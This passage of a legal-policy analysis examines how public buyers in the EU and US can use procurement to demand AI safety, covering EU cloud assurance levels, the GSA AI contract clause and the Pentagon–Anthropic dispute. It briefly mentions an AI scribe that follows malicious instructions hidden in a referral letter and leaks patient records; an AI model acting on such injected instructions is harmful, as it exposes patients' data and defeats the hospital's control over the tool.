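Under medical device law, which has replaced the law that applied in *Medipac*, even a scribe in the lowest risk class carries a CE marking as a device. The hospital therefore cannot reject it as unsafe just because a doctor suspects it is, but it can still test how well the scribe writes notes in French. A purely administrative scribe would have neither this marking nor the AI Act's, so the hospital would have the most freedom to set its own requirements, but the law would also protect patients least.

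### When many buyers ask for the same thing

Kunzlik's argument is most convincing for a single purchase by one hospital. A supplier that cannot meet Lyon's limit can still sell to Marseille. If every public hospital in France set the same limit, the supplier could lose most of the French market, much as it would if parliament had made the limit law.

A government order to its own hospitals would be even harder to describe as a customer's choice. Sanchez-Graells concluded that a draft of the AI Act would stop member states from imposing the high-risk duties on low-risk systems across their public administrations. If that is right, France could not order all its hospitals to treat every AI scribe as high-risk, although a single hospital might choose to do so.

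The line between purchasing and regulation is hard to draw. Ten hospitals can buy together to get a better price, and hospitals with similar patients may well choose similar limits without being told to. A national purchasing body that writes one specification for the whole country falls somewhere between purchasing and regulation. A court would probably consider how much of the market the requirement covers and whether individual hospitals can depart from it. Even a small purchase can break the treaty's rules, as Dundalk's did with a single water main.

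The AI Act may limit the use of procurement to make AI safer for everybody. A large developer will change its product only if many buyers adopt the same requirement, but the more widely a government imposes that requirement, the more it resembles a national rule that the Act may not permit.

The EU could avoid the conflict by setting requirements for all public buyers itself. The leaked draft of the new procurement law, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on Public Procurement*, would have allowed this for environmental requirements on certain products "where uniform approaches are needed to avoid market fragmentation". The same approach could work for AI safety, because the legislators who set the common level in the AI Act can also set a higher one for public purchases.

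## Are Europe's new preferences for European cloud and AI a form of safety requirement?

In 2026 the European Commission proposed two laws that would set out what public bodies across the EU should consider when they buy AI. The Cloud and AI Development Act, proposed on 3 June, deals with AI systems and cloud computing, the renting of computing power, storage or software over the internet. The Public Procurement Act, proposed on 9 September, covers almost every kind of public purchase. Both cite security and public order or safety as grounds. But most of their new requirements concern where a supplier comes from and who controls it, and European officials can use safety as a pretext as easily as American ones.

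### Who has a right to equal treatment?

The rule that protected bidders in Helsinki and Kaunas does not protect every firm, as the Court of Justice made clear in two railway cases. In *Kolin* (C-652/22), decided in October 2024, a Turkish construction company that had lost a Croatian contract to build a railway line complained that the buyer had let the winner add to its documents after the deadline. The judges did not examine the complaint because Kolin could not rely on the EU's procurement rules. Turkey has no agreement with the EU that opens public contracts to firms from both sides on equal terms. A buyer may decide whether to admit a firm from a country without such an agreement, and may treat its offer less favourably than others.

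*Qingdao* (C-266/22), decided in March 2025, concerned a Chinese train manufacturer that bid for a Romanian contract with a local partner. During the competition, Romania changed its law to exclude firms from countries without an agreement. The Court repeated that these firms have no right to equal treatment, but held that only the EU may legislate on their access. So France could not pass a general law barring Chinese firms from hospital tenders, but the hospital in Lyon could reject a Chinese bidder.

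Covered suppliers are in a much better position. American firms have treaty rights for the contracts that the EU has listed in the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA). A foreign company that bids through a subsidiary in Dublin or Luxembourg usually counts as an EU firm under procurement law, and the large American cloud companies can generally bid this way. A government worried about American influence over such a subsidiary therefore has to look at who controls it.

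### What the trade treaty permits

The GPA's rules on specifications resemble the EU's own. Buyers should describe performance where appropriate, use international standards where these exist, and add "or equivalent" if they have to name a brand. Lyon's limit of 10 faulty notes in 1,000 would be compatible with these rules, because a covered American firm can meet it on the same terms as a French one.

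European preference is harder to reconcile with the treaty. For covered contracts, the treaty forbids buyers from treating a local firm worse because it is foreign-owned. It also forbids "offsets", conditions meant to encourage local development, such as a required share of domestic content.

A government needs an exception to do these things. One exception covers arms and other purchases indispensable for national security or defence. Another allows measures necessary to protect public order or safety, or human life and health, unless they amount to arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. A safety requirement that applies equally to all suppliers will rarely need either exception.

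It is unclear how far the treaty covers AI. The Austrian Ministry of Justice explains, in a note on the Industrial Accelerator Act, another proposal from 2026, that coverage depends on who is buying and what, so nobody can draw up a single list of countries with secure access. The EU's schedule includes "computer and related services", a category from a 1991 United Nations classification that probably includes hosted AI. But the United States left several computing services out of its schedule, including "teleprocessing and timesharing", an old term for using someone else's computer remotely. The EU appears to cover a service only for suppliers from countries that offer the same service in return. American firms may therefore have a weaker right to sell hosted AI to European public bodies than the EU's schedule suggests.

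### Four levels for cloud services

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services, and the *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) give the criteria for each.

At level 1, the provider must be established in the EU and keep its infrastructure and its customers' data there, unless the buyer explicitly asks for something else. The provider may have an American parent company, but any provider under foreign control must guarantee that the parent's country does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. Chinese rules in force since 2021 impose a similar reporting duty.

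Level 2 still allows foreign control, but the provider must have legal and technical measures that stop its parent, or the parent's government, from reading customer data, interrupting the service or imposing foreign sanctions through it. Staff must work in the EU. The provider needs a full list of its software components and, once a suitable scheme exists, a cybersecurity certificate. Nobody may use data from the service to train an AI system that a non-EU country or company operates.

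Level 3 requires staff who are EU citizens and excludes providers under foreign control, unless the Commission has approved the country. Level 4 has no such exception and bars foreign companies from having effective control over the design or maintenance of the software. The levels don't cover hardware, so even a level 4 service could run on American chips.

A scribe that doctors use over the internet would probably count as a cloud service, but the levels don't suit it well. The ownership rules apply to the provider and its direct subcontractors. In Northampton's chain, Tandem has a direct contract with Accurx, but Microsoft's contract is with Tandem. If a French firm sold a scribe through a similar chain, the American company that runs the language model could apparently fall outside the ownership test at level 3. The model itself would probably fail at level 4, because an American developer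 decides its design.

### Who must use which level, and who checks?

Every member state would have to assess its public services within a year of the law entering into force, and every two years after that. The assessment would identify activities that help preserve public order, in fields such as defence, policing, justice, energy and health, and assign each one level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission could overrule a level it finds inappropriate. All other public bodies would have to use at least level 1. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*, levels 3 and 4 are for "extremely critical areas". France, for example, might propose level 3 for emergency dispatch and level 2 for a hospital's patient records. A body that had to change provider would have at most 12 months to do so.

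A buyer may depart from the levels in exceptional cases: if no recognised service meets its need and no reasonable alternative exists, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bidder, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. The first exception could matter a good deal for AI if recognised providers can offer few capable models.

For level 1, providers assess themselves and publish a statement of conformity. A national authority reviews the evidence, unless the provider is a small or medium-sized firm, in which case the statement counts automatically throughout the EU. Levels 2 to 4 require an independent audit, which the provider pays for and has reviewed every year. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result, and the auditor must not have sold the provider other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months.

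Auditors know how to handle most of the evidence, such as leases, payroll records, passports, shareholder lists and data-flow diagrams. This is an advantage over a typical AI safety requirement, because an auditor can establish who owns a company far more reliably than whether its model will follow an instruction hidden in a referral letter.

### When do 15 points decide an award?

Article 32 of the European Commission's text sets out separate rules for "innovative" cloud services and AI systems but does not define "innovative". Buyers would have to score how much each bidder contributes to a European cloud and AI ecosystem. Bidders would earn points for software and hardware designed or made in the EU, technology developed there, and innovation that makes supply more secure.

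These criteria must pass much the same test as Helsinki's did in *Concordia Bus*, and they must also be "ancillary and not decisive". Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) notes that the suggested maximum, 15 points out of 120, appears in the recitals, the explanatory part of the text. It is guidance for buyers, not a fixed cap.

Suppose Lyon treats its scribe as innovative and receives two valid offers. Offer A costs €600,000 and relies on American technology. Offer B costs €660,000 and is largely European. Lyon scores price with the common proportional formula.

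| Criterion | Maximum | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 45 | 45.0 | 40.9 |
| Functions | 40 | 34.0 | 33.0 |
| Safety tests | 20 | 18.0 | 12.0 |
| European added value | 15 | 2.0 | 14.0 |
| Total | 120 | 99.0 | 99.9 |

Offer B wins, although it costs 10% more and did clearly worse in the safety tests. Without the European criterion, A would have won by 11.1 points. The criterion changes the result whenever the more European offer gains more points on it than it loses on everything else. Under this formula, if one bidder gets all 15 points and an equally good rival gets none, the first bidder could charge almost 50% more and still win. If price were worth 60 points, it could charge only about 33% more.

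By "not decisive", the Commission presumably means only that the criterion's weight must stay small, since any criterion that carries points will decide some close contests. A losing bidder may well argue in court for the literal reading, which would forbid the result in the table. Lyon can limit the damage by putting its minimum safety limits in the specification.

### What the Public Procurement Act would add

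The September proposal would let buyers reserve a competition for EU and covered suppliers, require a minimum share of EU or covered content, or give such offers a scoring advantage, according to Loyens & Loeff. Kroet and Pandiello (2026) explain in *EU’s procurement overhaul sets framework for ‘European preference’* that the act sets common rules for preferences required by sector-specific laws, but contains no blanket duty to buy European. The Next Web's *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference* adds that the new framework applies across sectors, whereas the Commission's March "Made in EU" proposals left out cloud hosting.

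The two proposals would affect different firms. The preferences in the Public Procurement Act would mostly treat covered suppliers like European ones, so they would disadvantage a Chinese bidder more than a covered American one. Levels 3 and 4 of the cloud proposal would exclude firms based on who controls them, which would affect American providers most because they have most of the market.

However, the Commission could restrict covered status if a country failed to give EU firms the market access it had promised, according to the Commission press release that Europalov reprints. It could also do so to avoid dependence on a foreign supplier or to protect economic security. How such restrictions would work alongside the EU's treaty obligations is likely to be contested.

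The act's security chapter is closer to AI safety. Buyers would have to consider an open-ended list of "security and public safety interests", including cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and could end a contract or exclude a firm on security grounds after signing. Loyens & Loeff describe these as a dedicated set of rules. An AI scribe that leaks records when it reads a letter containing malicious instructions is a cybersecurity problem, so a hospital could perhaps use these rules against a supplier that refuses to fix it. The hospital would still have to define the problem and test for it.

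Neither proposal is law. Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act* says the act is unlikely to be adopted before late 2027. The cloud law would apply one year after it enters into force. Disagreement over European preference could slow both down. In spring 2026, the Austrian Ministry of Justice recorded that member states were divided over European preference in the talks on the Industrial Accelerator Act.

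### Which of the requirements make anyone safer?

The rules on foreign access and loss of service protect users from real risks. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 can oblige American providers to hand over data they control even if it is stored in Europe. Keeping servers in Frankfurt, as level 1 would allow, is therefore a weak safeguard by itself, and the additional measures at level 2 matter more. Loss of service is also a safety risk. If foreign sanctions or a dispute with a supplier cut off a hospital's records, patients in every ward could be harmed at once. Such a cutoff is much less likely than a wrong dose in a draft note, but doctors could not correct it by reading more carefully.

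Other requirements are industrial policy. Running an AI scribe on servers made in Europe does not make it more accurate. The proposal also sets a target of awarding at least 25% of cloud and AI procurement to innovative small and medium-sized firms, which does not directly protect patients. The European Commission is fairly open about this, as its text lists competitiveness and innovation as the first general objective and resilience and autonomy as a separate, second one.

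Some rules mix the two aims. To qualify for level 3, a foreign country must have adequate data protection and no power to make its firms disrupt a service. It must also keep its own cloud market open to EU providers and give them equivalent access to public contracts, so a country that protects patients' data well could still fail on trade grounds. The ban on training foreign AI also mixes the aims. It reduces the chance that a model reveals confidential data, but the criterion names only non-EU operators, although a European company's model could leak the same data. The list of audit evidence depends less on nationality, since it includes contracts that limit the use of data to delivering the service.

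None of the criteria in the European Commission's annexes concerns how an AI model behaves. They set no limit on invented facts and require neither tests with hidden instructions nor reports of dangerous answers. Auditors can ask for model cards, which are short descriptions of a model, but would use them to trace training data and confirm that customers' data stays in the EU. The explanatory memorandum leaves health and safety to the AI Act. That division of labour is reasonable, except that the AI Act barely regulates a scribe like Lyon's.

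The levels might still help indirectly. A hospital could learn from a list of software components which language model it is using. A provider that controls its own model can also more easily promise to give notice before the model changes, though Lyon would still have to ask for that notice.

### The Commission's case and the objections to it

According to the European Commission, EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three non-EU companies control more than 70%. The Commission fears espionage, sabotage, monopoly prices and political coercion. It also argues that the "sovereign" services cloud companies now sell do not solve the problem, because the parent companies are still subject to foreign law. Finally, several member states have written or are writing their own rules, which could split the single market again.

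The figures show dependence, but not how often it has led to harm. Such evidence is hard to get for rare and severe events, and a government would be foolish to wait for the first shutdown. There is a good case for applying higher levels to police databases and emergency services. The case for extra points for European hardware is weaker, because buyers would have to award them whether or not anyone had identified a risk.

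A common objection from industry is that the rules could lower quality. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warns that they could push institutions towards certified providers "that cannot support serious AI workloads". If so, the rules would improve safety in one sense and reduce it in another, because a hospital would give up a more accurate model for one that no foreign government can switch off. The exception for services without a reasonable alternative would help if hospitals dared to use it.

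Other firms think the proposal is too mild. Eurosmart's *Position Paper on the Cloud and AI Development Act CADA* (2026) asks that organisations in highly critical sectors be required to use level 3 or 4. Eurosmart represents the digital security industry. Its members could expect to sell more under such a rule, but it could still be right about the risk.

Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes the Act's approach as based on risk rather than on excluding non-EU providers. That is fair for levels 1 and 2, but level 4 excludes providers under foreign control, and level 3 does too unless the Commission has approved their country.

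For contracts that the GPA covers, a trading partner could object that these levels discriminate by ownership and that the European points are an offset. The Commission justifies the assurance levels under the treaty's exception for public order and safety, but the recital on the 15 points doesn't mention that exception. If a dispute reached the World Trade Organization, the points would probably be harder to defend than a level 4 requirement for a defence ministry.

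The Commission has already used this kind of scoring in its own procurement. In April 2026 it awarded cloud contracts for EU institutions to four providers, in a tender worth €180 million according to The Brussels Times' *EU's €180m cloud contract sparks scrutiny over sovereignty scoring system*. The tender used two scores for sovereignty. So many people asked how the Commission had applied them that it published *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). Buyers can evidently run such a competition, but if the Commission found its scores hard to explain, a small hospital may struggle to explain its own.

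### A reversal of 1985?

In its 1985 White Paper, the Commission complained that public authorities kept their contracts within their own countries. It now wants them to count European origin in a bidder's favour. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Single Market* points out that EU rules have until now discouraged buyers from using such criteria, partly through fear of legal challenges.

The contradiction is smaller than it seems, because the 1985 programme aimed to remove barriers between member states, and the cloud proposal keeps that aim. A service that one country recognises would be recognised in all of them, and governments would have to ensure that data can move freely within the EU. Dundalk could not insist on an Irish cloud, just as it could not insist on an Irish pipe.

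European preference also has a precedent. When the Community opened water, energy, transport and telecommunications contracts in 1990, it let buyers reject offers for supplies if more than half the value came from countries that had no agreement with it. If two offers were otherwise equivalent, buyers had to prefer the European one unless it cost over 3% more. The new criterion for AI could outweigh a far larger price difference, and it would also apply to bidders from countries with such an agreement.

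## What does the US federal government require of the AI it buys?

The US federal government has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act. But unlike the criteria in the European Commission's cloud proposal, its purchase terms include rules on how a language model should behave. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, tells agencies what to demand. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other agencies, has turned much of this into a standard contract clause. The Department of Defense has made its own demands, including that a supplier loosen its restrictions.

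### What the budget office tells agencies to demand

OMB's memos bind agencies, so they affect a company only through the terms an agency puts in its contracts. In April 2025, Memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, directed agencies to include certain terms when they buy AI, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). One of these terms protects data, and *AI for Government*, an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, links the memo to GSA's later ban on training language models with government data. The memo is also the source of GSA's term "American AI", which means systems "developed and produced in the United States". These terms protect the government as a customer but hardly regulate what the model does.

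The second memo, M-26-04, sets requirements for language models' answers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. That December OMB's director told agencies how to carry it out in the memo, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Under the first of its two principles, "truth-seeking", a language model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

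Truth-seeking would help a hospital, since an AI scribe that marks a dose as unclear is safer than one that guesses. But the memo sets no maximum error rate and includes no test, so an agency that wants a limit like Lyon's 10 faulty notes in 1,000 has to set it itself. Neutrality is harder to measure, because people disagree about which answers to political questions are neutral. In Europe, a neutrality criterion might fail if the buyer could not check it, as happened with Austria's points for renewable electricity.

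The memo covers the language models that civilian and military departments buy. It exempts national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. An agency that obtains a model under a free open-source licence doesn't have to apply the requirements either, but should examine the model before using it. The memo also doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses for its own administration.

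Agencies must request four things from a vendor:

- the acceptable use policy, in which the developer explains what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, covering matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Large developers probably have most of this ready, so meeting the minimum takes them little extra work. An agency that wants more can ask for the results of bias tests, the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, or details of any training done abroad. It can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal one. Read literally, that includes US states with their own AI rules as well as the EU. The memo advises agencies not to demand a model's weights (the numbers set during training)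 and acknowledges that a reseller may know little about a model it didn't build.

Agencies must label the relevant terms as "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A single slanted answer would not be enough to justify termination. Since December 2025, agencies have had to put such terms in every new tender for a language model. They should also add them to older contracts, where practicable, before extending those contracts. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

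### How the GSA clause works

GSA published drafts of its clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, in March and June 2026 and released the final text in late September. It issued the clause as a "class deviation", which lets the agency apply a new purchasing rule before completing formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October and stays in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

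According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA's clause applies when a language model is a material feature of the product and government data goes into it or comes out of it. The clause would cover an AI scribe that a US veterans' hospital orders through GSA, but not a chatbot that a building contractor uses only for his own paperwork.

If the clause conflicts with the supplier's terms of service, the clause prevails, even if a user has clicked to accept those terms. Software firms normally sell on their own standard terms, so without this rule a user who clicked "agree" might weaken a protection that the government had negotiated.

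The supplier must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or run the model, but the final text counts a firm as a subcontractor only if it handles government data. In a chain like Northampton's, the clause would bind the scribe company and the cloud company that runs the model. It apparently would not bind the developer that trained the model if the developer never receives the data, so the firm that decides how the model behaves may have no obligations to the hospital. The supplier remains responsible for carrying out the clause, and must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors and keep evidence that it did so.

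The supplier must also notify the government's contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation. An invented allergy in a patient's note might not count as one, because the clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate, and the model can still invent an allergy despite them. Lyon's draft clause on incidents would cover more of what a hospital needs to know, since it applies to serious harm to patients whether or not the supplier broke a rule.

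When a supplier replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor while the old one still runs. The trial lasts at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The supplier must also report any change that materially weakens the model's guardrails, increases its bias or makes it less truthful, within seven days of identifying the change. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post for private buyers, Zava (2026) points out that this is not advance warning. Doctors could work with a worse AI scribe for a month before the supplier noticed, and the supplier would still meet its deadline if it reported the change within the next seven days.

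The supplier has less to do when another company retires the model. It must pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which told its customers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A supplier that took all five days to pass this on would have left an agency 54 days, which is enough for a proper trial if the agency has its tests ready.

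The right to test is probably the clause's most useful safety term. The government may run its own automated tests on the product as its staff use it, and the supplier must make best efforts to provide the tools for this. A hospital could repeat its test every month and compare the results. The clause sets no pass mark, so the hospital has to decide how many errors are too many. The government may also suspend use "at any time", so the hospital doesn't have to prove a failure before it switches the scribe off.

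For products that work through several steps, such as searching records before drafting a letter, the supplier must provide a summary of the steps the system recorded. The clause describes the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". When the contract ends, the supplier must delete the government's data, including any model weights it has adjusted for the government.

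### What happened to "any lawful Government purpose"?

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went much further. It gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and forbade the system to refuse requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the ban targeted the controls around the model, such as filters, standing instructions and restrictions on use. Suppliers did not have to retrain their models. The draft also allowed only American AI, without foreign components, and gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma.

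The ban on refusals was in tension with the government's other demands. OMB had just told agencies to request every vendor's acceptable use policy, and GSA now proposed to override much of the content of those policies. Baker Botts saw a second conflict, with the duty to be truthful, because developers often make a model refuse questions that it cannot answer reliably. For example, if the maker of a medical scribe had blocked it from suggesting doses for newborns because its suggestions were often wrong, removing the block to comply with the ban would have made the product less accurate.

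Suppliers complained about the clause's broad scope, the unlimited licence and the ban on foreign components, which covered even open-source data and research, according to Kramarczyk and Robbins in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA extended the comment period and then rewrote the clause. The June version limited the licence to the purposes defined in the contract and required suppliers to "maximize" their use of American models rather than use them exclusively, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also dropped the reference to diversity and, as Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes, the ban on refusals. GSA does not seem to have restored the unlimited licence or the ban on refusals in the final text, so the demand for any lawful use is not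 a standard term. An agency can still negotiate for it in a particular contract, and the Secretary of Defense's order of January 2026 requires his department to do so.

The June draft still drew more than 75 comments, many of them about who should be responsible for a model. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its software platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no authority to make one for the whole government. Nvidia, the chip maker, objected that a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may have no relationship with the government and never see its data. Such a developer could not accept the duties, so the rule would have shut its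 model out of federal contracts. Microsoft shared the concern about open models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that firms can be responsible only for what they control.

The problem these companies described is real, and Northampton's hospital has it too, though the companies had an obvious interest in lighter duties. GSA largely accepted Nvidia's suggestion that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". It also decided that contractors need not pass the rules on foreign control down to fully open models, whose makers publish the code and training data, but it did not exempt models with published weights and unpublished training data. GSA did not agree to the withdrawal Palantir requested, but it capped what a contractor pays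 to remove a system after a termination for cause at 25% of the order.

The trade association ACT (2026) had asked GSA to tie the clause to the amount and sensitivity of the data involved. That would have brought the clause closer to the risk classes in the EU's AI Act. As it stands, the clause treats a tool for drafting press releases much like one that writes medical notes.

GSA also cut most of the language on unbiased AI. The procurement scholar Tillipman welcomed the cut in Will's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), calling the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. But the clause still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center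 for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the remaining words to pressure a vendor, though with less leeway than before. The cut also changes less than it appears to, because the executive order and M-26-04 still oblige agencies to put the two principles into their contracts.

### Which terms are about safety?

The clause mixes several aims. The table sorts its main terms by what they mostly serve.

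| Aim | Terms in the final clause | Main change since March |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Testing by the government, trials of new models, notice of weaker guardrails, right to suspend | The government may suspend use at any time, not only until the supplier fixes a problem |
| Data protection | Limits on access to government data, deletion at the end of the contract | Duties passed down the chain now depend on who handles the data |
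| Political neutrality | Tests for ideological content, documents about bias on request | GSA removed the list of principles |
| Freedom of use | Precedence over the supplier's conflicting terms | GSA dropped the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals |

The clause is mainly about data protection, as the title of the June draft, "Basic Safeguarding of Data", suggests. Its safety terms are mostly procedural. They give an agency information and time, and leave it to decide what is safe enough. That is defensible for a clause covering thousands of different uses, but it protects hospital patients, for example, only if somebody at the hospital tests the AI and acts on the results.

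Some terms serve two aims. An agency can use its right to test a model to check for made-up drug doses or for opinions the administration dislikes, and the supplier must help in either case. The duty to make the model accurate comes from the executive order on "woke" AI, but a doctor would want it too. The preference for American models is a separate aim, closer to the Commission's points for European technology than to anything in the table.

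### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

GSA published its March draft just after a dispute between the Department of Defense and Anthropic over much the same demand. The department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's language model, for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused, the government told agencies to stop using the company's products, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). GSA also removed Anthropic from its standing list of suppliers. Baker Botts reads GSA's draft clause as extending the department's demand to every AI vendor.

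The disputed uses were autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. The department said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement, but that no company should dictate its operational decisions.

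The department's position has some merit. Voters can replace a government but not a supplier's policy team, and an army can't easily plan around restrictions that differ from one company to the next. However, "lawful" is a weak limit where legislators have not yet considered a technology. A developer may also know better than its customer where its model fails, and permission to use a model in a weapon does not make it reliable enough for that use.

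Either side could refuse the other's terms, and the department could have bought from another company. Instead it labelled Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain and told defence contractors that they could not do even unrelated business with the company. Anthropic sued. On 27 August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the measures were "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She found that the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism during the negotiations and that no credible threat justified it, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Her order permanently blocks the measures but leaves the department free to stop using Claude (*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, in the newsletter Popular AI, 2026).

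Anthropic had brought a second, narrower case in the federal appeals court in Washington. In September the court upheld the supply chain label, with one judge dissenting, and Anthropic was considering its options (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges relied on a broad reading of a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. As of early December 2026, it therefore appears that the department may keep Anthropic out of its supply chain under that act, while Lin's order blocks the wider campaign.

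Civilian agencies have meanwhile gone back to buying Claude. In October GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic to give them a 40% discount on usage (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). The Washington ruling may still affect other suppliers. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that contractors will become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. That would matter because the public often learns what a dispute is about only when one side complains.

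### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, within days of the final GSA clause, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

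These commitments cover how a company runs its whole business, including its work on models that no agency buys, while the GSA clause covers only products the government pays for. But an agency can suspend a product or end a contract if the supplier breaks the clause, and it has no such remedy if a company misses the accord's deadline. The company would mainly risk losing the government's goodwill, which Anthropic's experience suggests matters.

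## Can a US state use its purchasing to require AI safety?

The GSA clause covers only federal purchases. US states also buy AI, for hospitals, prisons and benefit offices, and some want stricter rules for it than the federal government does. Congress can override a state law, but purchase terms are harder to override, provided the state is acting as a customer and not as a regulator.

### California's order of March 2026

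On 30 March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). He gave the state's Department of General Services and Department of Technology 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want to sell to the state. In these certifications, companies would "attest to and explain" their safeguards against illegal content (such as child sexual abuse material), harmful bias, and violations of civil rights and liberties, including unlawful surveillance.

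Under Newsom's order, only the recommendations were due on 28 July, and he wrote that the state "may" add the certifications to its contracting. An opinion piece, Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026), overstated the order's effect by predicting that the new standards would control access to California's market from that date. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) more accurately calls the order "legally modest in its ambition". According to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), it lacks the force of law and does not direct agencies to reopen existing contracts. By early December the state did not appear to have published either the recommendations or a certification.

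The order's three subjects also leave out much of what a hospital would consider safety. For example, an AI scribe that records an allergy the patient doesn't have is not distributing illegal content or violating civil liberties. The list is open-ended, so the agencies could add accuracy or security. Even then, an attestation is only the supplier's own account, and the website State of AI points out that the order requires no outside audit.

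California's older purchasing rules would do more about the scribe. A bidder that fails to report its use of generative AI risks disqualification, according to the California Department of General Services' *2025 Summary of GenAI Changes*. Once the state knows about the AI, it can add special terms to the contract or reject the offer as too risky. For general office tools, the California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* requires departments under the governor to assess the risk of each intended use before they buy. They keep assessments of low-risk uses on file, but must send those of moderate-risk and high-risk uses to the Department of Technology and wait for its review. Local governments can buy through the same contracts, but the state only encourages them to assess the risks.

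N-5-26 also covers companies that the federal government newly labels supply chain risks. If California's chief information security officer finds such a label improper, the state will issue guidance so that its departments can keep buying from the company. Bloomberg Government connects this provision to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, though the provision may not cover Anthropic because it refers to "new" labels and Anthropic's came before the order. California is probably free to spend its own money this way, because the label concerns the Pentagon's supply chain and not a state's office software.

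Finally, Newsom asked for reforms to stop the state from contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. The state would then be judging companies by their past conduct, even conduct unrelated to the product on offer, and this part of the order is the most likely to cause legal trouble.

### When is a state a customer?

The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against firms from other states or excessively burden trade between states, even where Congress has passed no law. The market participant rule exempts a state from these limits when it is buying or selling.

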